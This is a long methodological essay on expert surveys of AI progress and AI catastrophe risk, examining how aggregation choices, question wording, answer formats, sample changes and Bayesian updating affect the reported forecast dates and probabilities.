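Adamczewski would combine people's probabilities using the median instead of the mean, though he says he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. Suppose five people put the chance of FAOL by some year at 0%, 5%, 10%, 95% and 100%. The mean is 42% and the median is 10%. If the middle person changes from 10% to 90%, the mean rises to 58% and the median rises to 90%.

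The real FAOL answers look rather like this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one large cluster of curves near 0% and another near 100%. An average close to 50% therefore reflects a split between two groups. He finds no such split for HLMI.

For both milestones, the median curve starts below the mean curve and overtakes it near the 50% mark. The two methods therefore give similar dates for a 50% chance but quite different dates for a 20% or 80% chance.

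A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to confident forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the first forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric method gives about 1%. The method fails on the raw survey data because a single forecast of zero makes the whole result zero, so Adamczewski replaced extreme forecasts with milder ones. He found that the published averages roughly match the geometric method when forecasts below 10% are raised to 10% and those above 90% are lowered to 90%. If the most confident respondents know something the others don't, that information is largely missing from the published curve.

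Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073 gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. Interpolating roughly between the published points suggests that weighting each person equally would bring the date forward by about a decade. His pooled forecast also reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either published curve (2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL). A mixture of two curves lies between them, so pooling alone can't produce this earlier date, which comes from taking medians.

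His reason for pooling is that readers will remember one number anyway and choose the one they like. He looked at 20 papers that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

He also argues that anyone who refuses to pool the two milestones should refuse to pool the two formats. The original analysts pooled the formats without presenting them separately. His criticism of the presentation is fair, although the two milestones, unlike the two formats, may not concern the same event. He concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" across such framings, but he regards this as a rather philosophical point.

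| Choice | Effect on the date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities or fixed-years format (HLMI) | 2040 or 2057 |
| Tasks, occupations or both pooled | 2047, 2116 or 2073 |
| Mean or median of probabilities | Small, though large for the 20% and 80% dates |
| Family of curves and fitting rule | Very small |
| Number that replaces "never" | Very small |

The 50% date changes a lot with what people read and how they had to answer, but little with the statistical choices. FAOL is a partial exception because half its data stop well before that date.

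### A vote share reported as a probability

Analysts can also change a forecast by misdescribing the answers, even if respondents' opinions are steady. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a panel of more than 300 experts. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, so experts appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance.

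A critic objected in November 2025 that the institute had asked respondents to predict the share of a panel's votes. A respondent might be certain about what AI will be like in 2030 and still expect the panel to disagree about what to call it. If she expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid", she should answer 30% despite her certainty.

If a forecaster gives each possible future $w$ a probability $P(w)$ and expects a share $s(w)$ of the panel to choose "rapid" in that future, the average share she expects is

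$$\sum_w P(w)\,s(w)$$

This average equals her probability that "rapid" is the best match only in special cases, such as when she expects the panel to be unanimous whatever happens. The question also didn't tell forecasters to report this average. Someone who thinks unmistakably rapid progress is 51% likely could answer 51%, or 100% because a unanimous vote for "rapid" is the most likely result.

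A co-author of the report replied that asking people to predict the panel's verdict lets the survey's organizers reward accurate answers to a question that no measurement can settle. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answers still aren't probabilities. The critic also complained that the summary had left out the words "best matching", which made it sound as if experts were forecasting every detail of a scenario. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress as the closest match.

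## How wording changes the stated chance of catastrophe

Grace and colleagues also ask ESPAI respondents how likely AI is to lead to disaster, using four different questions. In the five-outcome question, every respondent assumes that HLMI will exist at some point, then divides 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each respondent also answers one of three randomly assigned direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

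The direct questions differ only in the cause they specify and in whether they set a time limit. The wording and these results for 2023 come from AI Impacts, except the last column, which comes from Grace and colleagues. The figures for the five-outcome question are for the "extremely bad" answer.

| Question | Cause | Period | Answers | Median | Mean | At least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
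| General | "future AI advances" | No limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | No limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Five-outcome | HLMI | "in the long run" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Grace and colleagues describe the direct-question shares in one passage as the share of people who answered more than 10%, and elsewhere as the share who answered at least 10%. "At least" must be right, because if 51% had answered more than 10% on the control question, its median would have been above 10%, and it was not.

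None of the four questions is about extinction alone, though headlines often describe the answers as "the chance of extinction". Someone who sees a 1% chance that humanity dies out and a 9% chance that it survives without any power over its future should answer 10% to the general question.

Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", with medians of 5% or 10%. The AI Impacts FAQ goes further and treats it as a robust finding that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. (A 5% chance within 100 years is also at least a 5% chance over all time.) These medians look steady compared with a gap of 69 years between two dates, but the means are less steady.

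### Loss of control as one route among several

Losing control of AI systems is one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. People could also cause one on purpose, for example by using an obedient AI system to design a virus. The chances have to add up:

$$P(\text{catastrophe from AI})=P(\text{through loss of control})+P(\text{in some other way})$$

The general question should therefore get answers at least as high as the control question. In 2023, however, its median answer was 5%, compared with 10% for the control question. Taken at face value, these medians imply that the outcome in the control question is twice as likely as the broader outcome that includes it.

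Most of that doubling arises because respondents favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once half of a group answers 10% or more. 47% of respondents gave such an answer to the general question, and 51% did to the control question. If another 3 in every 100 people had answered 10% instead of 5% to the general question, its median would also have doubled, but its mean would have risen by only 0.15 percentage points.

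The four-point gap between those shares could also be due to chance. With groups of this size, the gap's standard error (roughly, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance) is about 2.4 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more, in either direction, about one time in eleven.

The 3.2-point difference between the means is harder to attribute to chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for answers this spread out, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, and chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The standard deviation would have to be about 34 points for the gap to fall within the usual margin of error. Answers with these means can be that spread out only if about one person in seven says 100% and everyone else says either 0% or 10%.

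So researchers probably did give the narrower question slightly higher answers in 2023, but the violation is small. By the argument used earlier for tasks and occupations, the shares imply that at least 4% of researchers would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions, compared with at least 34% for HLMI and FAOL. The 2022 wave can't confirm the effect because only 149 people answered the general question and 162 the control question, too few to distinguish a three-point gap from sampling noise.

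Naming the cause may have made the catastrophe easier to picture, and a more detailed description can raise the probability people assign to an event (discussed in a later section). Some respondents may also have misread the control question as asking how likely catastrophe would be if humans couldn't control AI. That probability can be higher than the answer to the general question without contradiction.

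The 100-year limit lowered the estimates, as it should. The mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, and the share answering at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, a drop of about two and a half standard errors. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a discussion of the results on the forum LessWrong, thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. Researchers on average seem to agree, since they place all but about two of the 16 percentage points within 100 years. This is some evidence that respondents read the questions carefully and adjusted their answers when the event they were forecasting changed.

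### The wider category with the lower average

The five-outcome question asks about extremely bad outcomes, which seem to include the extinction and permanent disempowerment covered by the general question, so its answers should be at least as high. But its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question. That gap is more than six times its standard error even on the most cautious assumptions, so it is much firmer evidence of a wording effect than the gap between the general and control questions. The medians do not show the gap, because both are 5%.

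The answers could be defended on the grounds that the five-outcome question is about the impact of HLMI, and weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe. But if every catastrophe from HLMI counts as extremely bad, the average chance of one can be no higher than 9%, so at least 7 of the 16 percentage points would have to come from AI that falls short of HLMI. A virus designed with today's kind of AI might be such a case, but it is odd to think that nearly half the danger comes from systems that can't yet do everything people can. If respondents had mainly been thinking of deliberate misuse, we would also expect lower answers to the control question than to the general one.

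A better defence is that people may not consider disempowerment extremely bad. The commenter on LessWrong suggested that some respondents might even think it good. Someone who imagines humans living comfortably under the care of machines could count that outcome in the general question but put it under "on balance bad" in the five-outcome question, where the only example of an extremely bad outcome is extinction. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or disempowerment, because the median answers to the two questions were close. The means suggest the opposite, or at least that many people put disempowerment outside the "extremely bad" category.

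The answer format may matter too. A respondent with no idea might say 50% when asked about catastrophe alone and 20% when it is one of five outcomes that must add up to 100%. Such answers would raise the mean on the direct questions and could leave both medians at 5%. (A later section covers this tendency, partition dependence.)

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the team framed the extinction question. The comparison gives this objection some support, because people stated a higher average chance of catastrophe when the question covered only catastrophe. But the lower figure isn't necessarily the accurate one. The five-outcome question could just as easily push the number down by making people divide the total between catastrophe and four other outcomes.

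Unlike the dates, these answers can be compared person by person. Nearly every respondent who reached the end had answered both the five-outcome question and one direct question, so anyone could count from the published answers how many people gave catastrophe a higher chance than all extremely bad outcomes combined. If the excess comes mainly from people who said 50% on the direct question, that would support the "no idea" explanation, but if it is spread across people who gave careful-looking numbers such as 3% and 8%, they more likely had different events in mind for the two questions.

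The averages in the five-outcome question add up to 100%, as they must, but the medians (10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, from best to worst) add up to only 75%, so together they don't describe a typical respondent. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### What moved between the waves

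The stated chance of catastrophe fell on one question between 2022 and 2023, then rose on another between 2023 and 2024. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which reports the general question and all three direct questions together. The combined 2023 figures are a weighted average of the three groups.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome | Median 5%, mean 14%, 48% at 10% or more (559 answers) | Median 5%, mean 9%, 38% at 10% or more (2,704) | Not in Portfolio's account |
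| General | Median 5% or 10% (149) | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, 47% at 10% or more (1,321) | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Control | Median 5% or 10% (162) | Median 10%, mean 19.4%, 51% at 10% or more (661) | Only in the combined figures |
| 100-year | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4%, 41% at 10% or more (655) | Only in the combined figures |
| All direct questions | No combined figure | Mean 16.6%, about 47% at 10% or more (2,637) | Mean 18.2%, 51% at 10% or more (1,489) |

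On the five-outcome question, the mean fell by more than a third while the median stayed at 5%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%. Most of those probably said exactly 5%. With so many answers at one number, the median hardly ever moves. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that even if the least concerned people had all dropped out or skipped the question, the true median would be the 45th or 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. The median is therefore little affected by missing answers, but it is also poor at detecting changes of opinion.

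The share of people answering at least 10% fell by ten points between 2022 and 2023. That is about four standard errors, so chance is not a good explanation, but something other than opinion may have changed. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, and only 559 of the 738 people who took part in 2022 answered the five-outcome question. If the other 179 had all answered below 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36% instead of 48%, and there would have been no fall. It's unlikely that all of them would have answered that way, but if they were less concerned than the people who did answer, that could account for part of the drop.

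The team also changed the order of the questions in 2023. About half of that year's respondents rated everyday harms from AI, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Thinking about these harms might make extinction seem more remote, or it might put people in a gloomy mood. Comparing the two halves of the 2023 sample would show which, if either, happened.

If the fall does reflect a change in opinion, respondents moved away from both extremes rather than simply becoming more optimistic, since the average for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly.

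The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016, but Grace and colleagues report a median of 2% in a separate 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors that used the same five outcomes. The repeated 5% may therefore not reflect a settled view in the field.

The general question's median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while its mean rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or more in 2023, the median could double with a shift of only a few points in that share. On all the direct questions together, the share answering at least 10% rose by about four and a half points, nearly three times the standard error. Concern therefore probably did increase a little among those who took the survey, but it would be a serious mistake to read the doubled median as a doubling of concern.

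The team measured the two changes with different questions, so they do not amount to a fall followed by a recovery either. The 2024 figure from the five-outcome question would show whether the 2023 drop lasted.

### When percentages give way to odds

All four ESPAI questions ask for a percentage. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that asking in a different format could change people's answers far more than anything in ESPAI did.

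Their main study was a forecasting tournament in 2022. The participants included 88 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests), 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 general experts on existential risk. The researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, compared with 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% for the graduates, 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

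In a follow-up survey, graduates from the same sample were given examples of low-probability events, such as being struck by lightning, and then gave their own estimates as odds of "1 in X". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. Grace and colleagues also cite an almost millionfold gap in the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI.

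The percentage format probably raised the first answer. People who think in whole numbers can't choose anything between 0% and 1%, and they would have to write 0.0000067% to express "1 in 15 million" as a percentage. Someone who means "very unlikely, but possible" may well answer 1% or 5%.

The second answer isn't obviously closer to the truth. Seeing the examples may have helped people understand small probabilities, but it also gave them a reason to class extinction with the rare events on the list. The resulting figure is hard to defend. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. The graduates' odds were about a thousand times lower, even though they were supposed to cover nuclear war and AI as well as natural disasters.

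Karger and colleagues also changed the examples and the format at the same time, so we can't tell from their result which change caused the difference. A study could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. Another group could see examples of fairly likely events. If that group gave higher estimates, the examples would be suggesting answers as well as explaining the scale.

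The medians also don't show how many people changed their minds. In principle, the half of the sample with the lowest estimates could have produced the whole drop while the most worried people did not change their estimates.

### Whether AI researchers would do the same

Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they expect expertise and quantitative training to weaken it. They also note that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. If percentages inflated the answers of people with no practice in judging small risks, one would expect people with practice to give lower answers.

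That last point is weaker than it looks, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to spend time thinking about it. Respondents with long experience in their field gave slightly lower answers, if anything. According to AI Impacts, 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Neither comparison tests whether the answer format matters, since everyone used percentages.

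In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gave a personal view that the format had probably affected the tournament's experts less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views. Superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

This reason doesn't carry over well to ESPAI. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts reports that people who had thought about this a little or very little had the same median answer as the whole sample, 5%. We would expect this if 5% is partly a conventional way of saying "small, but not negligible". Machine learning researchers are certainly more numerate than the average graduate, which may protect them from wording effects, but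 those without a considered view lack the protection that one would give.

If the effect did carry over, the median would be easier to shift than the mean. Suppose that everyone who answers 5% or less really means something close to zero. The 2024 mean would still be at least 6.5%, even with every answer below 25% set to zero, because 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance. For the mean to fall to one in a million, researchers who now say 25%, 50% or 90% would also have to abandon those answers. Some might, but it is harder to believe that someone who writes 50% was trying to express a tiny number.

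*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that used an adapted version of ESPAI's general question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' figure. The organisers had added a qualification about "unimpeded" development, but the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing in a number, and answered more than two years later. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

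The institute's employee said a project on forecasting low probabilities was under way. In late 2025, a co-author of the institute's LEAP report wrote that the panel's surveys tested framing and how people enter their answers, with results to follow. The most useful test for ESPAI would be to ask a random half of respondents to answer the general question as odds, without any examples.

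## How far the forecasts moved between surveys, and whether new evidence explains it

The team asked about HLMI and FAOL in nearly the same words in each wave, so wording can't explain why the dates changed. Either researchers changed their minds or different researchers answered.

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. Over the same two periods, the FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Portfolio reports that over the next fourteen months, to the end of 2024, the HLMI date moved another 5 years earlier and the FAOL date another 18.

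Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thus expected a 10% chance two years later than those surveyed in 2016, even though they expected a 50% chance sooner.

Forecasts for nearer milestones moved much less. Of the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of doing the task moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. The average shift was 1.0 year earlier. (The paper gives a standard error of 0.18 years, but the standard deviation it reports, 2.0 years over 32 tasks, implies 0.35. The shift is distinguishable from zero with either figure.) Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 individual tasks had moved later, even though the date for HLMI, which covers every task, had moved earlier.

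### Whether different samples explain the shift

Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 with Yuen's test, which compares two averages after removing the highest and lowest answers, so that a few people who write "never" can't determine the result. They applied it only to the fixed-probabilities format, where respondents give a number of years.

| Milestone | Fall in the average wait for even odds | Confidence interval |
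|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 years (a slightly longer wait) | −2.7 to 2.4 |

These figures slightly overstate the change of opinion, because someone who believes in a fixed calendar date will name a wait more than a year shorter when asked again fourteen months later. The HLMI and FAOL intervals are still well above zero after this correction, so chance differences in who answered are a poor explanation.

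A lasting difference between the two samples could still produce a significant result. The 2023 wave added four publication venues, but forecasts by authors from the two original conferences and from the new venues differed by only about three months on HLMI and six years on FAOL. Respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, and made up 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region of study the team reports. Even if the 2022 sample had contained no one educated in Asia, the change in make-up would account for only about four years of the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast.

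Unfinished questionnaires are harder to rule out as an explanation for the change, because 27% of those who started the 2022 survey didn't complete it. A smooth curve through the published 2022 points gives about a 35% chance of HLMI by 2047, while the 2023 forecast gives 50%. For the 2022 figure to reach 50% with everyone included, those who dropped out would have needed to put the chance at about 90% on average, which isn't believable for people who merely gave up on a questionnaire.

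The 2024 wave's authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds its respondents. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a representative sample would have given a date earlier than 2042, and the forecast has moved more since 2023 than the surveys show.

The cleanest comparison surveys the same people twice. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) did this in *Forecasting AI Progress*, with a survey held mostly in autumn 2019. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to an earlier answer in the same format. Those 49 people's combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so small a group, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't show whether they changed their minds.

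Zhang and colleagues also surveyed new respondents, whose median forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 wave when analysed by the same method. They read this as stability, but the new respondents were asked about an easier milestone, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Since an easier milestone should come sooner, either opinion had moved somewhat later since 2016 or respondents paid little attention to the definition.

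No one has published a similar comparison for 2022 and 2023, when the large change happened.

### Why years exaggerate the change

If news raises the whole aggregate curve a little, the point where it crosses 50% moves earlier, and how far it moves depends on how steep the curve is there:

$$\text{shift in the median year}\approx\frac{\text{change in probability}}{\text{slope of the curve near 50\%}}$$

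Suppose the forecast chance of reaching a milestone by each year near the median is 12 percentage points higher in a new survey than in the previous one. The median then moves 12 years earlier if the chance grows by 1 point with each later year, but 48 years earlier if it grows by only a quarter of a point.

The actual shifts look very much like this. The table compares the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for each milestone, using smooth curves fitted through the published 10% and 50% points. The last two columns give the chance of arrival by the 2023 median year, which is 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

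| Milestone | Shift in the median year | Years away in 2022 and 2023 | Chance on the 2022 curve | Chance on the 2023 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 13 years | 37 and 24 | About 35% | 50% |
| FAOL | 48 years | 142 and 93 | About 35% | 50% |

The two forecasts moved by about the same amount when measured as probabilities. A different interpolation method puts the 2022 chances for both milestones nearer 40% than 35%, so the two changes are still similar.

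The waits also shrank by the same proportion, about 35% each. A single change of view could explain both falls, which is simpler than supposing that researchers separately revised their forecasts by 13 years for software and 48 years for jobs. If they came to think that AI was progressing about one and a half times as fast as they had assumed, every wait would shrink by a third, including the delay between tasks and occupations. The 2024 figures roughly fit this, with a fall of about a quarter for HLMI and a fifth for FAOL. This would explain why the two dates moved together, but not why they are so far apart.

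This also helps explain why forecasts for nearer milestones moved so little. If a task has even odds of being achieved within eight years, and its forecast curve has the same shape as the 2022 curve for HLMI, its probability climbs by about 5 percentage points a year near the middle. A 15-point rise would then bring the even-odds date forward by only three years. The steeper curve therefore accounts for much of the difference between the 13-year shift for HLMI and the one-year shift for the average task, but researchers do seem to have changed their minds less about the tasks.

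A flat curve also magnifies sampling error. The FAOL forecast rests on 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022. If individual probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible when many people answer close to 0% or 100%, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 5 points. Near the FAOL median, the curve climbs by about 0.3 points a year, so a shift of about 16 years by chance would not be unusual. The 28-year move between 2016 and 2022 is less than twice that size, so chance could explain it without any news about AI. The 48-year move that followed is harder to attribute to chance, since the 2023 group was much larger and the change was about three to five standard errors.

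### How much a rational forecaster can move

A 15-point change may still be too large if nothing happened to justify it. This can't be judged directly, because nobody knows how much researchers should have learned from each event of 2022 and 2023. Economists have found a way to test some changes of opinion without that knowledge.

The test starts from the idea of a *Bayesian*, a forecaster who revises probabilities by the rules of probability as information arrives. Her probability now must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one:

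$$p_{\text{now}}=E[p_{\text{later}}]$$

If she expected her probability to be higher on average next year, she would already have a reason to raise it today.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, draw a further consequence from this. They measure movement by the squared change in probability, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Expanding the square and using the equation above gives

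$$E\big[(p_{\text{later}}-p_{\text{now}})^2\big]=p_{\text{now}}(1-p_{\text{now}})-E\big[p_{\text{later}}(1-p_{\text{later}})\big]$$

The expected movement in a Bayesian's beliefs equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. When she changes her mind, it should on average be because she has learned something, and she should end up correspondingly more certain. Someone who keeps making large revisions but stays as unsure as before is probably not a Bayesian.

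In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will land heads. Her forecast starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty of ¼ × ¾.

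The aggregate chance of HLMI by 2047 went from about 35% to 50%, so the same calculation gives a squared movement of 0.15², or about 0.023. Uncertainty rose from 0.228 to 0.25 instead of falling by that amount.

This only looks like a violation. The rule concerns the average over everything that might have happened, so any single step towards 50% will appear to break it. When the coin watcher's first toss lands heads, she moves from 25% to 50% and her uncertainty rises too, though her reasoning is perfect. It is more useful to compare the 2022–2023 change with the total movement a Bayesian should expect before the answer is known, which is 0.228 for one who starts at 35%. The change was about a tenth of that, which is not much for a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

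The survey series could hardly have failed this test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a forecaster who starts at 50%, a total movement above 2.07 in a single sequence of probabilities is enough to reject Bayesian reasoning at the usual 95% confidence. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is lower, at about 1.31. Four waves allow only three changes, so reaching even 1.31 would take very large swings. A forecast that went from 50% to 0%, then to 73%, then back to 0% would only just exceed it.

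The aggregate can also differ from every individual's opinion and hide how those opinions change. Suppose half of a group moves from 20% to 80% and the other half from 80% to 20%. The average stays at 50%, although everyone has moved 60 points. The aggregate HLMI date barely moved from 2016 to 2022, which is equally consistent with individuals holding steady and with many changing their minds in opposite directions. Or suppose half of the group is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2047 and half is certain that it won't. The average is again 50%, which looks like maximum uncertainty with plenty of room to move, but a Bayesian who is certain can't move at all. The survey waves also sampled mostly different people.

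No such test exists for dates. A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, so a change in it can be too big. An expected quantity, such as next year's inflation, has no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expectations could be likely for some Bayesian. The same is true of forecast dates. Someone may reasonably move a date by decades if a small chance of a very long delay has disappeared. The 48-year change therefore can't show irrationality unless it is first converted into a change in probability.

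A proper test would follow many individuals. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes how to calculate movement minus the fall in uncertainty for each person's sequence of probabilities, average the results, and check whether the average differs from zero. For ESPAI, this would mean asking the same few hundred researchers every year how likely HLMI is by dates such as 2035 and 2047.

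Individual researchers' forecasts would probably show some excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless answering would add to the excess. If a researcher's stated probability misses her real opinion by 10 points in a random direction each time, her expected squared movement rises by about 0.02, almost as much as the aggregate's squared movement in 2022–2023. But independent errors of that size average out to well under a point across several hundred people, so they can't have moved the aggregate by 15 points.

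### When a revision can be foreseen

The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey since 2016. One could argue that researchers should have seen the pattern and made the full revision at once.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains why this inference is too hasty. A Bayesian can't expect her probability to change on average, but she can often predict which way it will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise. Her expected confidence is still 99%, because the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is large.

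His example closer to AI, which he credits to Katja Grace, is of a passenger in a boat on a river. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is now 8%. She knows in advance that she will most likely see no sign, and that her risk will then rise to 10%.

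AI researchers might be in a similar position. For example, a researcher might give HLMI by 2047 a 35% chance. She thinks there is an 80% chance that progress will continue over the next year, which would raise her forecast to 40%, and a 20% chance that it will stall, which would lower it to 15%. The average is still 35%. If the odds were the same each year, she would have about an even chance of revising upward three times in a row without making any mistake, so a few successive shifts toward earlier dates are weak evidence of irrationality.

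A Bayesian must never think it more than $1/x$ likely that her probability will grow $x$-fold, so the limit is 50% for a doubling and 10% for a tenfold rise. The rise from 35% to 50% is a factor of 1.43, so a Bayesian in 2022 could have given it a chance of up to 70%. Researchers therefore didn't have to be confident that their forecast would stay below 50%, and the rise doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

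The limit matters more for very low probabilities. Carlsmith discusses a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, then sees an impressive new system and finds that the risk feels like at least 1%. By the sceptic's own numbers, the chance of such a rise should have been about one in fifty thousand. If the new system was roughly what he had expected, his original number was not a considered forecast.

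Carlsmith admits to a mild version of the same mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then, so the 5% implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival if they did. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that. He revised his estimate mainly because he noticed what his existing beliefs implied, and new evidence played little part.

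He also writes that he had expected, "in the abstract", that language models would improve quickly, but some part of him was still surprised when he used one of the 2023 models. If many survey respondents had the same experience, they could have made much of the 2023 shift in 2022, using evidence that was already available.

If an earlier estimate was wrong, Carlsmith thinks it best to say "oops" and change it rather than keep it for the sake of consistency. A forecaster who does this improves her forecast, even though she fails the Bayesian test.

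### Learning, catching up, or following the news

New evidence is the natural explanation for the shift, because the surveys took place before and after a year of surprising progress in AI. The main surprise was how well machines could handle language. If this explains the shift, the survey data should show that forecasts for language tasks moved more than those for games and robots.

Forecasts shortened more for language tasks than for games or robotics. Sorting the tasks in the significance tests by hand gives eleven that are mainly about language, such as translating, transcribing speech and writing a history essay. Their average forecast wait fell by 2.7 years. For ten tasks involving games or robots, such as StarCraft, poker and folding laundry, it fell by 1.0 year, slightly less than the time between the surveys. The largest falls were for writing a bestselling novel or story (6.1 years)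 and for answering factual questions that have no settled answer (5.0 years), while the wait for automated truck driving did not fall. If respondents had no opinion and were only reacting to general excitement, the wait would have fallen for every task.

The pattern is imperfect. Only seven of the 32 task forecasts changed significantly when considered individually, and one of those was for a robot beating the fastest human runners in a race through city streets, a task to which chatbots are barely relevant.

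Progress on language tasks doesn't by itself explain the earlier HLMI forecasts, because HLMI requires machines to master even the slowest task, and the forecasts for physical tasks hardly moved. Some respondents who were asked about FAOL may have expected earlier automation of AI research to speed up progress on the remaining problems, including the physical ones. AI Impacts reports that this group's forecast date for fully automating the job of AI researcher moved a quarter of a century earlier. The same reasoning can't fully explain the HLMI group's forecasts, at least in aggregate, because the 2023 forecasts put the automation of AI researchers later than HLMI.

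There is good evidence that the forecasts reacted late to progress in AI. By 2019 researchers had already noticed that language systems were improving. Zhang and colleagues found that the forecast date for a machine-written bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034 since the 2016 survey, and they suggest new language models as a possible reason. Yet the HLMI date did not move then, or in 2022, when 56% of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time in it. Over the next fourteen months it moved 13 years earlier. The evidence is unlikely to have arrived so unevenly.

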